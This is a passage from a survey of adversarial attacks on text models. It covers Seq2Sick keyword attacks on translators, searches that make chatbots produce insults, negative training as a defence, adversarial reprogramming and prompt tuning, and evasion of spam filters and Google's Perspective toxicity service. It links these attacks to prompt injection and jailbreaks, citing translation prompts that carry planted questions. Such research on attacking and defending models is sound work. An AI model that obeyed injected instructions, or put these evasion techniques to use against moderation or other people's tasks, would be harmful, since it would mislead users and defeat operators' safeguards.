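Cheng and colleagues wanted to make the model write words it would not otherwise have written. Their example is an English sentence about a policeman helping protesters. Changing one word of the German translation, from "hilft" to "verhaftet", would tell German readers that he was arresting them.

Their attack, Seq2Sick, is a white-box search for an input that makes a keyword appear anywhere in the output. Leaving the position open makes the task easier, and the loss for a keyword k reflects this:

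L(k) = minₜ max{−ε, max_{y≠k} zₜ(y) − zₜ(k)}

Here zₜ(y) is the score that the model gives word y at position t, before it turns scores into probabilities. The difference between the two scores is how far the keyword scores below the best other word. If that gap is 5, 2 and 4 at three positions, the loss is 2, and the search works on the second position. The loss stops falling once the keyword scores ε higher than every other word. With several keywords, the attack adds their losses. To stop two keywords from competing for the same position, it ignores any position where a keyword already has the highest score.

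The search changes the embeddings of the input words and adds a penalty for the size of the changes:

R(δ) = ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖

δᵢ is the change to the i-th word's embedding, and ‖δᵢ‖ is its length. A more common penalty adds up the squares of these lengths. Moving ten words by 1 each would then cost 10, while moving one word by 10 would cost 100, so the search would alter nearly every word. Without the squares, both cost 10. The method also resets very small changes to zero, which leaves most words as they were.

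After every step, Seq2Sick replaces each altered embedding with the embedding of the nearest real word. A version that found the best embeddings first and converted them to words only at the end failed in all 100 attempts.

They tested the attack on an English–German translator and on a program that writes headline-length news summaries. The summaries in this table are for the Gigaword news collection.

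| Keywords required | Success, summaries | Words changed (of about 30) | Success, translations | Words changed (of about 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Many of these successes are doubtful because the attack changed the meaning of the input. To get "police arrest" into the summary of a report on food shortages, it changed "north korea is entering" to "north detectives is apprehended", so a summary that mentions a police arrest is fairly accurate. To check whether the meaning had changed, the team ran a sentiment classifier on one set of altered news sentences and found a different sentiment in only 2.2 per cent. But the sentiment can stay negative even when the subject changes from food shortages to an arrest.

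Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how common this was. They ran Seq2Sick on an English–Chinese translator, and it got the keyword into 59 per cent of translations. But in 44 per cent of its adversarial examples, the attack had added an English equivalent of the keyword to the source, so the translator was right to include it. If these do not count as successes, the success rate is about 33 per cent.

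The team then tested a stricter task, in which the attacker must remove a word's translation from the output without changing the word itself. On the same translator, a modified Seq2Sick succeeded 47 per cent of the time and the team's own method 73 per cent. This test covered only removing words. The white-box attack in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) inserted keywords more often than Seq2Sick did.

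Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers, because readers notice changed words and the number of possible outputs is almost unlimited. The sharp drop in success from two keywords to three supports the second reason. But they also considered it trivial to change the output in some way, and reported that their method could do so every time. Their conclusion therefore applies only to attacks that try to steer the output.

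Both teams attacked models they had trained themselves, not live services such as Google's or Bing's. In either attack, the attacker has to control the text that someone else reads in translation, which is also the position of someone attempting indirect prompt injection. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker, who uploads a video with altered sound so that the platform's automatic subtitles mislead viewers. However, the attacker can change only the translation, because these systems do nothing else.

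An attacker can make a translator built on an instruction-following model do another task without searching for a special input. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), a large InstructGPT model was given a sentence to translate that contained an instruction to say why veins look blue instead of translating, and it answered the question. In one test from *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024), Claude 3 answered about 98 per cent of the questions it was supposed to translate.

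### Malicious replies from chatbots

In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), He and Glass tested whether a chatbot trained on friendly conversations could insult its users. They wrote a list of 1,000 malicious replies, such as insults, threats and refusals to help, and searched for inputs that would produce each one, without requiring the inputs to resemble existing text.

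They trained chatbots on three collections of dialogue. Ubuntu contains technical support chats, Switchboard contains polite telephone conversations, and OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue, much of it abusive. Their search, gibbs-enum, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 words for each position in the input and keeps the one that makes the target reply most probable. It makes up to 50 passes from each of ten random starting points. The trigger search that Wallace and colleagues published a year later works in much the same way.

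Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the input to consist of real words. In an earlier trial, the team let the search choose any embeddings, including ones that match no word. The search could then make the model produce 95 per cent of the replies on a list of normal ones and 7.2 per cent of those on the malicious list. In a version that pushed the inputs towards real words, the success rate on both lists fell to zero once the team converted the results into actual words.

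He and Glass counted two kinds of success. In a "greedy hit", the chatbot gives exactly the target reply under greedy decoding. In a "sample hit", the target is at least as probable, per word, as the real replies in the test data. The weaker version of a sample hit applies this threshold to the average log-probability of the target's words, and the stronger version applies it to every word. The table shows the share of malicious replies for which the search found a hit. In the last column, the input also had to be about as probable as ordinary text, so that a user might plausibly type something like it.

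| Training data | Top output | Every word likely | Average word likely | Average word likely, plausible input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 0.1% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 29.4% | 73.5% | 60.8% |

These figures are for chatbots with attention, a mechanism that gives some words of the input more weight than others. Chatbots without it were usually slightly harder to manipulate.

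A zero in the first column could mean that no suitable input exists or that the search failed to find one. To check, the team ran the search on 500 normal replies that they knew the Ubuntu chatbot could give. The search found inputs for 82.8 per cent of them, so it would probably have found some greedy hits on the malicious list if they were common. It found no inputs for any of 500 random strings of common words, even counting sample hits.

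In the other columns, sentences counted as "likely" can still be very improbable. On Ubuntu, the threshold is a probability of about 0.02 per word. A four-word threat that just meets it has a probability of 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million, because the end-of-sentence marker counts as a fifth word. Real replies are just as improbable individually, because there are so many possible replies. A user is very unlikely to see any particular sentence on the list. The chance of seeing some abusive reply is higher, but the experiment did not measure it.

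The likely victim is an ordinary user who types a harmless question, so no attacker is needed. For example, a question about changing a password made the Ubuntu chatbot likely to ask "what is your password". Over 70 per cent of the Ubuntu targets that met the stricter test with a plausible input did not appear in the training data, so the chatbots were not simply repeating abuse. Threats to kill were likely, partly because Ubuntu users often talk about killing a process, meaning stopping a program. He and Glass suggested that such replies occur because training never shows a model what not to say.

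### Negative training

Their follow-up, He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, added the missing lesson. For each malicious reply, the method searches for an input that makes the reply likely. If it finds one, it adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the reply less probable after that input:

θ ← θ − α · ∇_θ ln P(malicious reply | input found)

α sets the size of the step. The method then takes a normal training step on a real conversation, so that the chatbot doesn't forget how to talk, and repeats both steps until the reply is no longer likely. It goes through the whole list 20 times, with a new search for each reply every time.

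The first version also made common words such as "you" and "are" less probable in normal conversation, because they appear in many insults. The team fixed this by exempting six common words and the end-of-sentence marker. When training against "i hate you", for example, the method lowers only the probability of "hate".

They trained on 500 malicious replies and tested on another 500. On Ubuntu, the share of training replies that the search could make likely, by the every-word standard, fell from 16.4 per cent to zero. The share of test replies fell from 12.6 to 2 per cent, and to zero when they added 2,000 paraphrases to the training list. On Switchboard, by the average-word standard, the share of test replies fell from 27.6 to 13.4 per cent, and to 2.6 per cent with the paraphrases. The chatbots' perplexity on normal conversation rose only slightly.

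The two lists share no sentences but are very similar. For example, one has "you are stupid" and the other "you are so stupid". The results therefore show that the defence extends to close variants, but not whether it extends to new kinds of abuse. The same search produced both the training and test inputs, so a different search might still find inputs that get past the defence.

### Training a second model to write the inputs

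Gibbs-enum needs the chatbot's gradients and a new search for each target. *Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) avoided both by training a second model, the Reverse Dialogue Generator. It takes a target reply and generates a message meant to make a black-box chatbot produce that reply.

The team first sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the chatbot and recorded its replies. They trained the generator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learned to predict the post from the reply. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. The reward for a message is the similarity between the chatbot's reply O and the target O*:

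R = cos(ē_O, ē_O*)

ē_O is the average of the embeddings of the words in O, and cos is the cosine similarity. To attack a new target, the generator writes up to 200 candidate messages, and the attacker sends them all and keeps the one with the best result.

This measure ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" gets a perfect score when compared with "the man bit the dog". It can also give a high score to a reply that means something different from the target. When the target was "i'm sure she'll be fine", the reply "i'm sure she'll be a good one" scored 0.946.

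The generator reached a similarity of 0.5 for about 80 to 100 per cent of targets, but that threshold is low. When the team used real Twitter replies as targets and sent the chatbot the posts that people had been replying to, the average similarity was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the length of the target. The generator raised these averages to between 0.62 and 0.73. It did better on targets that the chatbot had produced in response to other posts. For those of four or more words, it reached 0.7 about 80 per cent of the time. Exact matches occurred, but the examples are bland sentences such as "i'm not ready for this".

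Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, instead trained a new generator for each target. For real Twitter replies, the average similarity rose further, to between 0.69 and 0.75. They also tried to make the chatbot use a chosen word in its reply, which worked for 65 per cent of common words and 30 per cent of a list of 50 offensive ones. The reward for this task was the gap between the target word's probability and that of the best other word, much like the loss in Seq2Sick, so the attacker needs access to the chatbot's probabilities.

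Both attacks work without gradients but need a great deal of access. The 2020 attack on whole replies began by sending the chatbot 200,000 messages, and its settings allow roughly 12,500 more per target. An operator who limited or monitored use could probably have stopped it.

These attacks mainly harm the chatbot's operator. Liu and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down soon after its release because users had got it to post racist and obscene messages. The attacker writes the whole input and receives the reply, so the input contains no trusted text for an outsider's words to override. This makes the attack closer to a jailbreak than to prompt injection, although these chatbots were not trained to refuse anything.

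In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a similar generator against Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-following model. They too started from reversed pairs of prompts and replies. In some runs, the generator learned mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the target sentence. This worked so well that the team had to penalise this strategy to make the generator find others.

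## Adversarial reprogramming: making a model perform a different task

An attacker who makes a chatbot give a chosen reply has to know that reply beforehand. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) removed this requirement. They made image classifiers do new tasks, such as counting squares in a picture, without working out the answers beforehand. They changed only the pictures, not the classifiers' parameters.

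### A picture frame that makes a classifier count

Suppose a classifier computes a function F and the attacker wants to compute a different function, g. Elsayed and colleagues put one function in front of the classifier and another behind it, so that

h_out(F(h_in(x; θ))) ≈ g(x)

The input map h_in turns x, an input for the attacker's task, into an input that the classifier accepts. The output map h_out turns the classifier's label into an answer to the attacker's task. The adversarial program θ is a set of numbers that the attacker learns once and uses with every input.

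The classifiers in the experiment sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, into 1,000 categories. For the counting task, the team generated images 36 pixels wide containing one to ten white squares. The input map placed each image in the centre of a picture 299 pixels wide and filled the rest with the program, which looks like a frame of coloured noise. A fixed output map paired the first ten ImageNet labels with the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

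To learn the program, the team minimised

E[−ln p(m(y) | h_in(x; θ))] + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct answer for x, m(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and p is the probability the classifier gives to that label. The program's pixels are θ = tanh(W), where tanh keeps every value within the allowed pixel range. The last term penalises large values in W to reduce overfitting. The attacker needs white-box access and some examples with known answers to learn the program, but can then use it on new images.

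Wallace and colleagues' trigger search, published a year later, also averages a loss over many inputs, but uses the same target label y* for all of them. In reprogramming, the target label depends on the input, so the classifier has to distinguish between the attacker's inputs.

The team tried two further tasks, classifying handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs in ten categories from CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy on images that the team had not used to learn the program. The last column is for untrained copies of the networks, with random parameters.

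| Network | Squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on each task. The CIFAR-10 results are well above that but only about as good as those of a simple network trained directly on the task.

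Adversarial training did not prevent reprogramming. An Inception V3 model trained on adversarial examples still reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST when reprogrammed. Such training prepares a network for small changes to its input, but an adversarial program can be as large and visible as the attacker likes. The frame around an MNIST digit has over 100 times as many pixels as the digit.

### Why a fixed bias cannot change the task

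Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that reprogramming cannot work on a linear model. Suppose a model gives an input x and a program p the score 2x + 3p, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. With p = 0, the inputs 1 and 4 score 2 and 8, so the model answers "yes" to both. With p = −2, they score −4 and 2, so the first answer changes to "no". This moves the cutoff for x from 0 to 3, but the two scores are still 6 apart, because each unit of x adds 2 whatever p is. With p = −100, the model answers "no" to every input below 150. An attacker can therefore bias this model towards one answer but cannot change the weight it gives to x.

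To change that weight, the program and the data have to interact. Many neural networks contain units that replace negative values with zero, written max(0, ·), and two of these are enough to show the effect. Take the score

max(0, 2x + 3p) − max(0, x)

for inputs between 0 and 3. With p = 0, the score is 2x − x = x. With p = −2, the first unit outputs zero for all these inputs, so the score is −x. The program has switched off one unit, and a larger x now lowers the score instead of raising it.

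Many of the universal attacks on text classifiers only had to bias the classifier's output. Behjati and colleagues, for example, added a word that pushed news items of every category into Science/Technology, which made the output depend less on the item. Adversarial reprogramming needs the output to keep depending on the input, because a program that pushed every MNIST digit into one class would be right only about 10 per cent of the time. The same distinction applies to prompt injection. A planted command to print a certain link has the same result whatever else the model reads, but a command to summarise the user's e-mails works only if the model still reads them and processes them in a new way.

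### Remapping the tokens of a text

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, replaced every token of the attacker's input with a token from the target model's vocabulary, because an attacker cannot put a frame of arbitrary numbers around a text. In one experiment, they took a classifier that sorted questions by the kind of answer required, such as a person, a place or a number, and made it sort surnames by origin. They paired the label for places with "Scottish", for example, and the label for people with "Portuguese".

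The program chooses a replacement for each letter of the surname by looking at that letter and the two on either side:

hᵢ = θ[0, tᵢ₊₂] + θ[1, tᵢ₊₁] + θ[2, tᵢ] + θ[3, tᵢ₋₁] + θ[4, tᵢ₋₂]

πᵢ = softmax(hᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the i-th letter, and each θ[j, t] is a list of scores, one for every token the question classifier knows. The program adds the five lists, converts the total into probabilities with the softmax function, and draws a token according to those probabilities. It turned "Murphy" into a meaningless sequence containing "world", "city" and "university". The classifier labelled this sequence a question about a place, the label that stood for "Scottish".

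A simple substitution table did much worse because it replaces each letter without looking at its neighbours. A full translation model would be more powerful, but training and running one would take about as much work as building a new classifier for the task, so the attacker would gain nothing.

Learning θ raises the usual difficulty of discrete search, because a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a single token. In the white-box attack, the team used a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which temporarily replaces the choice with a mixture of tokens. The weight of token n in the mixture is

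gₙ = exp((ln πₙ + rₙ) / T) / Σₘ exp((ln πₘ + rₘ) / T)

Adding the random number rₙ simulates drawing a token at random, and T is the temperature. If there are two tokens and ln π + r is larger by 1 for the first, that token has 73 per cent of the weight at T = 1 and over 99.99 per cent at T = 0.1. Training starts at a high temperature, where the gradient is useful, and lowers it until each mixture is almost a single token.

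The black-box attacker sees only the classifier's labels and must know its vocabulary. For this case, the team used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The program draws a sequence s and receives a reward R of +1 if the resulting label stands for the correct answer and −1 if it doesn't. The update is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇_θ Σᵢ ln πᵢ(sᵢ)

where α sets the size of the step. Tokens that led to a correct answer become more probable, and tokens that led to a wrong one become less so. The team found that this method needed careful tuning.

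The table shows five of the fifteen combinations the team tested. A CNN processes short runs of neighbouring tokens, and a Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions. The last column is for a small one-layer network they trained directly on the new task. Like the program, it processed five tokens at a time.

| Target model and original task | New task | White-box | Black-box | White-box, untrained target | Small network trained directly |
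|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, questions | Surnames | 97.0% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 71.5% |
| CNN, questions | Surnames | 99.2% | 88.9% | 93.1% | 71.5% |
| LSTM, surnames | Questions | 95.2% | 68.6% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
| Bi-LSTM, film reviews | Arabic tweets | 86.8% | 83.3% | 84.0% | 74.8% |
| CNN, film reviews | Arabic tweets | 87.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 74.8% |

Neekhara and colleagues concluded that the program exploits what the target model learned from its original task. The LSTM results support this, since the untrained LSTM did much worse than the trained one and worse than the small network. The other results suggest that the original training often mattered little. An untrained CNN sorted surnames with 93.1 per cent accuracy, and training on film reviews raised accuracy on Arabic tweets by less than three percentage points. The program may itself account for much of the accuracy because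 it is large. For surnames, θ contains 5 × 66 × 1,205 numbers, or almost 400,000.

In this attack, the attacker has to run every input through the program before sending it. Someone who can only add a sentence to another person's document cannot do that.

### From attack to tool

Making a fixed model do a new task is also useful for non-hostile purposes, because retraining a large model for every task is expensive. In *WARP*, Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) adapted reprogramming to RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter language model similar to BERT. They put up to 20 new embeddings around the input text, along with a blank for the model to fill in. They used the gradient to train these embeddings, plus one for each possible answer. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so each task required training fewer than 25,000 numbers.

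WARP scored 81.6 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests. Retraining the whole of RoBERTa scored 88.1, but no other entry that trained fewer than 25 million parameters scored higher than WARP. On the team's own validation data, the average score was 72.4 without the added embeddings, 82.1 with eight and 84.8 with twenty.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found reprogramming easier to understand for language than for images. There is no obvious reason why a photo classifier could read digits inside a frame of noise. Many language tasks, however, can be written as predicting missing text, which provides "a shared space for both program and data", as they put it. This is the lack of separation that David C described, so it makes a language model easy to reuse but also exposes it to prompt injection.

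The trained embeddings match no real token, so an attacker who can only send text cannot use them. WARP outperformed AutoPrompt, a related method from 2020 that searched for real tokens. Learning such embeddings became known as prompt tuning. Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), published at about the same time as WARP, trained values in the model's later layers as well as at the input. It ranked this method as more expressive than training embeddings alone, and training embeddings as more expressive than choosing real tokens. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) placed a single trained prompt before the input of T5, a Google language model, and came considerably closer than earlier methods to the results of retraining the whole model.

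Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a review, joined reprogramming, prompt tuning and ordinary written prompts in one formula:

f′(x) = O(f(I(x, c)))

The fixed model is f, and c is the context, such as written instructions or worked examples. The input map is I, and the output map is O. In Elsayed's attack, I adds a learned frame to the input, and O translates the label "ostrich" into "ten". With a written prompt, I puts the instructions before the text, and O often leaves the model's output unchanged because it is already the answer.

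The formula shows what the methods have in common, but it would fit almost any way of using a model without retraining it. It does not show that a frame of noise and an English sentence work by the same mechanism. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of why and when reprogramming works. They list prompt injection among the security risks of reprogramming, but their example, a prompt that gets a model to write hate speech despite its safeguards, is a jailbreak.

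### When reprogramming fails

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that untrained networks did badly because they had no learned features to reuse, but also considered that the random starting values might be poorly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) reports evidence for the scaling explanation. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network with default settings, these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić ran 50 images of random noise through each network to record suitable averages, then kept the network fixed. They also blended the digit faintly into the program instead of using the program as a frame around it. With the digit making up about 4.6 per cent of the mix, six untrained networks scored between 72.0 and 91.8 per cent on MNIST.

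They also proved that a two-layer network with random weights can be reprogrammed to do certain simple two-class tasks with accuracy as close to 100 per cent as desired, if the input is large enough and the network is no wider than the input. Much as in the small example with two units, their program leaves the units that help with the new task alone and pushes the others towards zero. A second proof shows that reprogramming can fail after long training on certain neatly separated data. Accuracy on some new tasks then approaches that of guessing, whatever program the attacker uses. Both results concern networks far simpler than those in the experiments.

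Adversarial reprogramming can fail even when the old and new tasks are similar. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried to reprogram networks that recognised handwritten Chinese digits to recognise the Arabic digits in MNIST. These networks reached only 19 to 22 per cent accuracy, while networks trained on ImageNet photographs reached over 90 per cent on the same task.

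Their explanation is that one program has to serve every input, so it works best when the changes that individual inputs need are similar. They measured this with

r = ‖g‖₁ / ((1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₁)

where gᵢ is the gradient for input i, g is the average of these gradients, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in a list. If two inputs have the gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and r is 2/3. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), they cancel out and r is 0.

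Across fourteen combinations of network and task, r correlated with accuracy at 0.98 when the team measured it after learning the program, but not significantly when they measured it beforehand. As Englert and Lazić objected, it is therefore unclear how anyone could use r to predict success. Zheng and colleagues also suggested that reprogramming works best when the original model has learned a complex function and the new task is simple, which fits the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

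Research on prompts has found similar limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix tuning on a GPT-2 with random parameters did barely better than always giving the most common label, and it seemed to have learned little beyond that label, which corresponds to the fixed bias in the linear example. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) cites a result by Petrov and colleagues that prefix tuning can only add a bias to the output of an attention layer, which severely limits it in transformers with few layers. In deeper networks, later layers can still combine this bias with the data.

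A model's training also limits what a prompt can make it do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) used networks trained to predict the flips of coins with random biases. A suitable prefix could make such a network predict a coin with one particular bias as well as possible, but not a coin that might have either of two biases. In theory, a prefix acts as evidence about the coin, and more flips narrow the estimate to a single bias rather than two separate ones.

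*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt of limited length made of real tokens is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. It also proves that such prompts cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. This limit resembles the one on forcing exact sentences, because a task with enough questions has more possible sets of answers than there are prompts, though most of those sets would be useless to an attacker.

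Longer prompts do not necessarily remove the problem. According to Yu and colleagues, when a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token, so the prompt largely determines the answer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves a limit on how much new information a transformer can learn from a prompt, however long the prompt is. None of these results rules out prompt injection, because the attacker usually asks for something the model can already do.

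### Stealing computation and hijacking someone else's task

The most direct use of reprogramming that Elsayed and colleagues foresaw was stealing computation. An attacker could make an online photo service's image classifier solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, in order to open accounts for sending spam. They also warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into "spies or spam bots". A prepared image or sound could reprogram a phone's assistant, and the harm would grow as assistants gained access to e-mail, calendars and credit cards.

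This warning describes much the same victim as indirect prompt injection, but the experiments did not test it, because the attacker always supplied the data and read the result. The output map would also have been an obstacle, because an assistant that answered "ostrich" would be useful only to someone who knew it meant ten. The team expected more flexible attacks on recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker would need to find inputs that triggered a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, and could then combine them into larger programs.

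In the reprogramming attacks that researchers demonstrated, the attacker owns the data, wants correct answers to the new task and uses a model that someone else pays for. The nearest equivalent in prompt injection is a user who gets a company's translation application to write poems. In indirect prompt injection, another person runs the task on their own data, and the attacker contributes only part of the text. The application may show the output to that person or act on it, so the attacker can do harm without seeing the output.

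Defences against theft of computation are of limited use against indirect prompt injection. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, protected a classifier by storing each customer's queries. Learning a program with black-box access takes many nearly identical queries, so the detector blocks an account when a new query is too close to several earlier ones. Attackers could reduce the number of queries by building the program on a substitute model first, but the detector remained effective. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page needs no account with the service and may never query it.

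## Attacks on commercial moderation and translation services

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on models they had trained or downloaded. Operators of commercial services keep their models' parameters private and can replace the models at any time, and some users profit from defeating these services. Spam filters were the first text classifiers that people tried to defeat for profit.

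### Spam filters and good words

By 2004 many e-mail filters were statistical classifiers that had learned which words were common in spam. Spammers disguised those words, writing "V1agra" for the name of the drug, as Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported from a conference at MIT. They also padded their messages with words that were common in legitimate e-mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, explained why this works on the most popular kind of filter, called naive Bayes. It gives each message the score

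S = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legit)]

and blocks the message if S is above a threshold. P(spam) is the share of all e-mail that is spam, and P(wᵢ | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word wᵢ.

Suppose half of all e-mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the threshold is also zero. If "pills" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate e-mail, it adds log₂ 8 = 3 to the score. If "cheap" is four times as common in spam, it adds 2. A message with both words scores 5, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday", each four times as common in legitimate e-mail. Each contributes −2, so the score falls to −1 and the filter delivers the message, which still advertises the pills.

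The filter only adds up the contributions, so these three words lower the score of any spam message by 6. Much like a universal trigger, the list works without a new search for each message. The filter POPFile was even easier to fool because it counted every repetition of a word. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reports that a spammer could exploit this with one word.

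The spammer still has to find out which words the filter scores as innocent. Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not do this, because the most innocent words in a person's e-mail are the names of friends and terms from work. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, tried the attack on his own filter in 2004. He recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) that adding random words got only 0.04 per cent of the messages through. He then put a remote image in each message, which told him when the recipient's program had displayed it. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. He considered the attack impractical, and an e-mail program can stop it by not loading remote images.

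Lowd and Meek measured the effort required more systematically. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

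| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Does not work | Does not work |
| Most common words in ordinary English | 898–1,920 (0) | 845–2,110 (0) |
| Words far more common in ordinary English than in spam, best list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

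Random words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them.

The tests in the last two rows require only the filter's decision, not its score. The attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. This version is just over the threshold, so adding a single good word can bring it back under. The attacker adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and a word is good if the filter lets the message through.

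The maximum entropy filter let through 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it. But its strongest weights were larger, so an attacker who could test words against it needed far fewer of them to get spam through. A developer who compared the filters only on ordinary e-mail would have chosen the one that was easier to defeat by this method.

Whether such an attack is worthwhile depends on the money involved. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million e-mails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Researchers who study attacks on laboratory models usually count queries without considering what a success is worth to the attacker.

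Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. When spam included words from the testing method that needed fewer queries, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 per cent less of it, and the maximum entropy filter 99.8 per cent less. After retraining on messages with such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The experiment does not show how well the retrained filters would have worked against a new list of words, and Lowd and Meek hoped that operators would retrain faster than spammers found new ones.

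Retraining also lets spammers influence what the filter learns. Graham-Cumming describes an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training. The filter began to treat those words as signs of spam, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

### Misspelled and negated insults

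In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers such as the New York Times used the scores to help moderate comments. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

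In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues attacked the API through its public demonstration page, which showed only the toxicity score. They took nine insulting comments from Perspective's website and altered them by hand. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89 per cent, but only 17 per cent when they misspelled "stupid" as "stuipd". Adding dots inside two words lowered the score of "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" from 90 to 15 per cent. An edit that worked on a word in one comment tended to work on the same word in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of useful misspellings. The researchers report no success rate, and they note that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, so an attacker might have to try several.

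Adding "not" caused the opposite problem. It changed the meaning but hardly changed the score, so "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83 per cent. A troll gains little from this error, which mainly affects people whose harmless comments the service flags. In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, Noever (2018) found the same weakness using a remark by Twitter's chief executive that the company sucked at dealing with trolls. Changing the remark to say that the company did not, and never had, lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.64.

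Jigsaw's product manager CJ Adams welcomed the research by Hosseini and colleagues and invited academics to help find and fix shortcomings, according to the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*. The company said the tool was still in development.

### Removing spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the test and found that most of the old misspellings no longer worked well. They also tried a new attack that removes all the spaces from a comment and adds the word "love". The table shows Perspective's scores for four of the nine comments.

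| Insult in the comment | Unaltered, 2017 | Misspelled, 2017 | Same misspelling, 2018 | No spaces, plus "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you're an idiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "They're stupid" | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| "stupid and ignorant" | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| "stupid and wrong" | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

The new attack lowered the scores of all nine comments to below 0.40, a range Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic. Nine short comments are a small sample, but the team also tested the attack on seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research, using much larger datasets.

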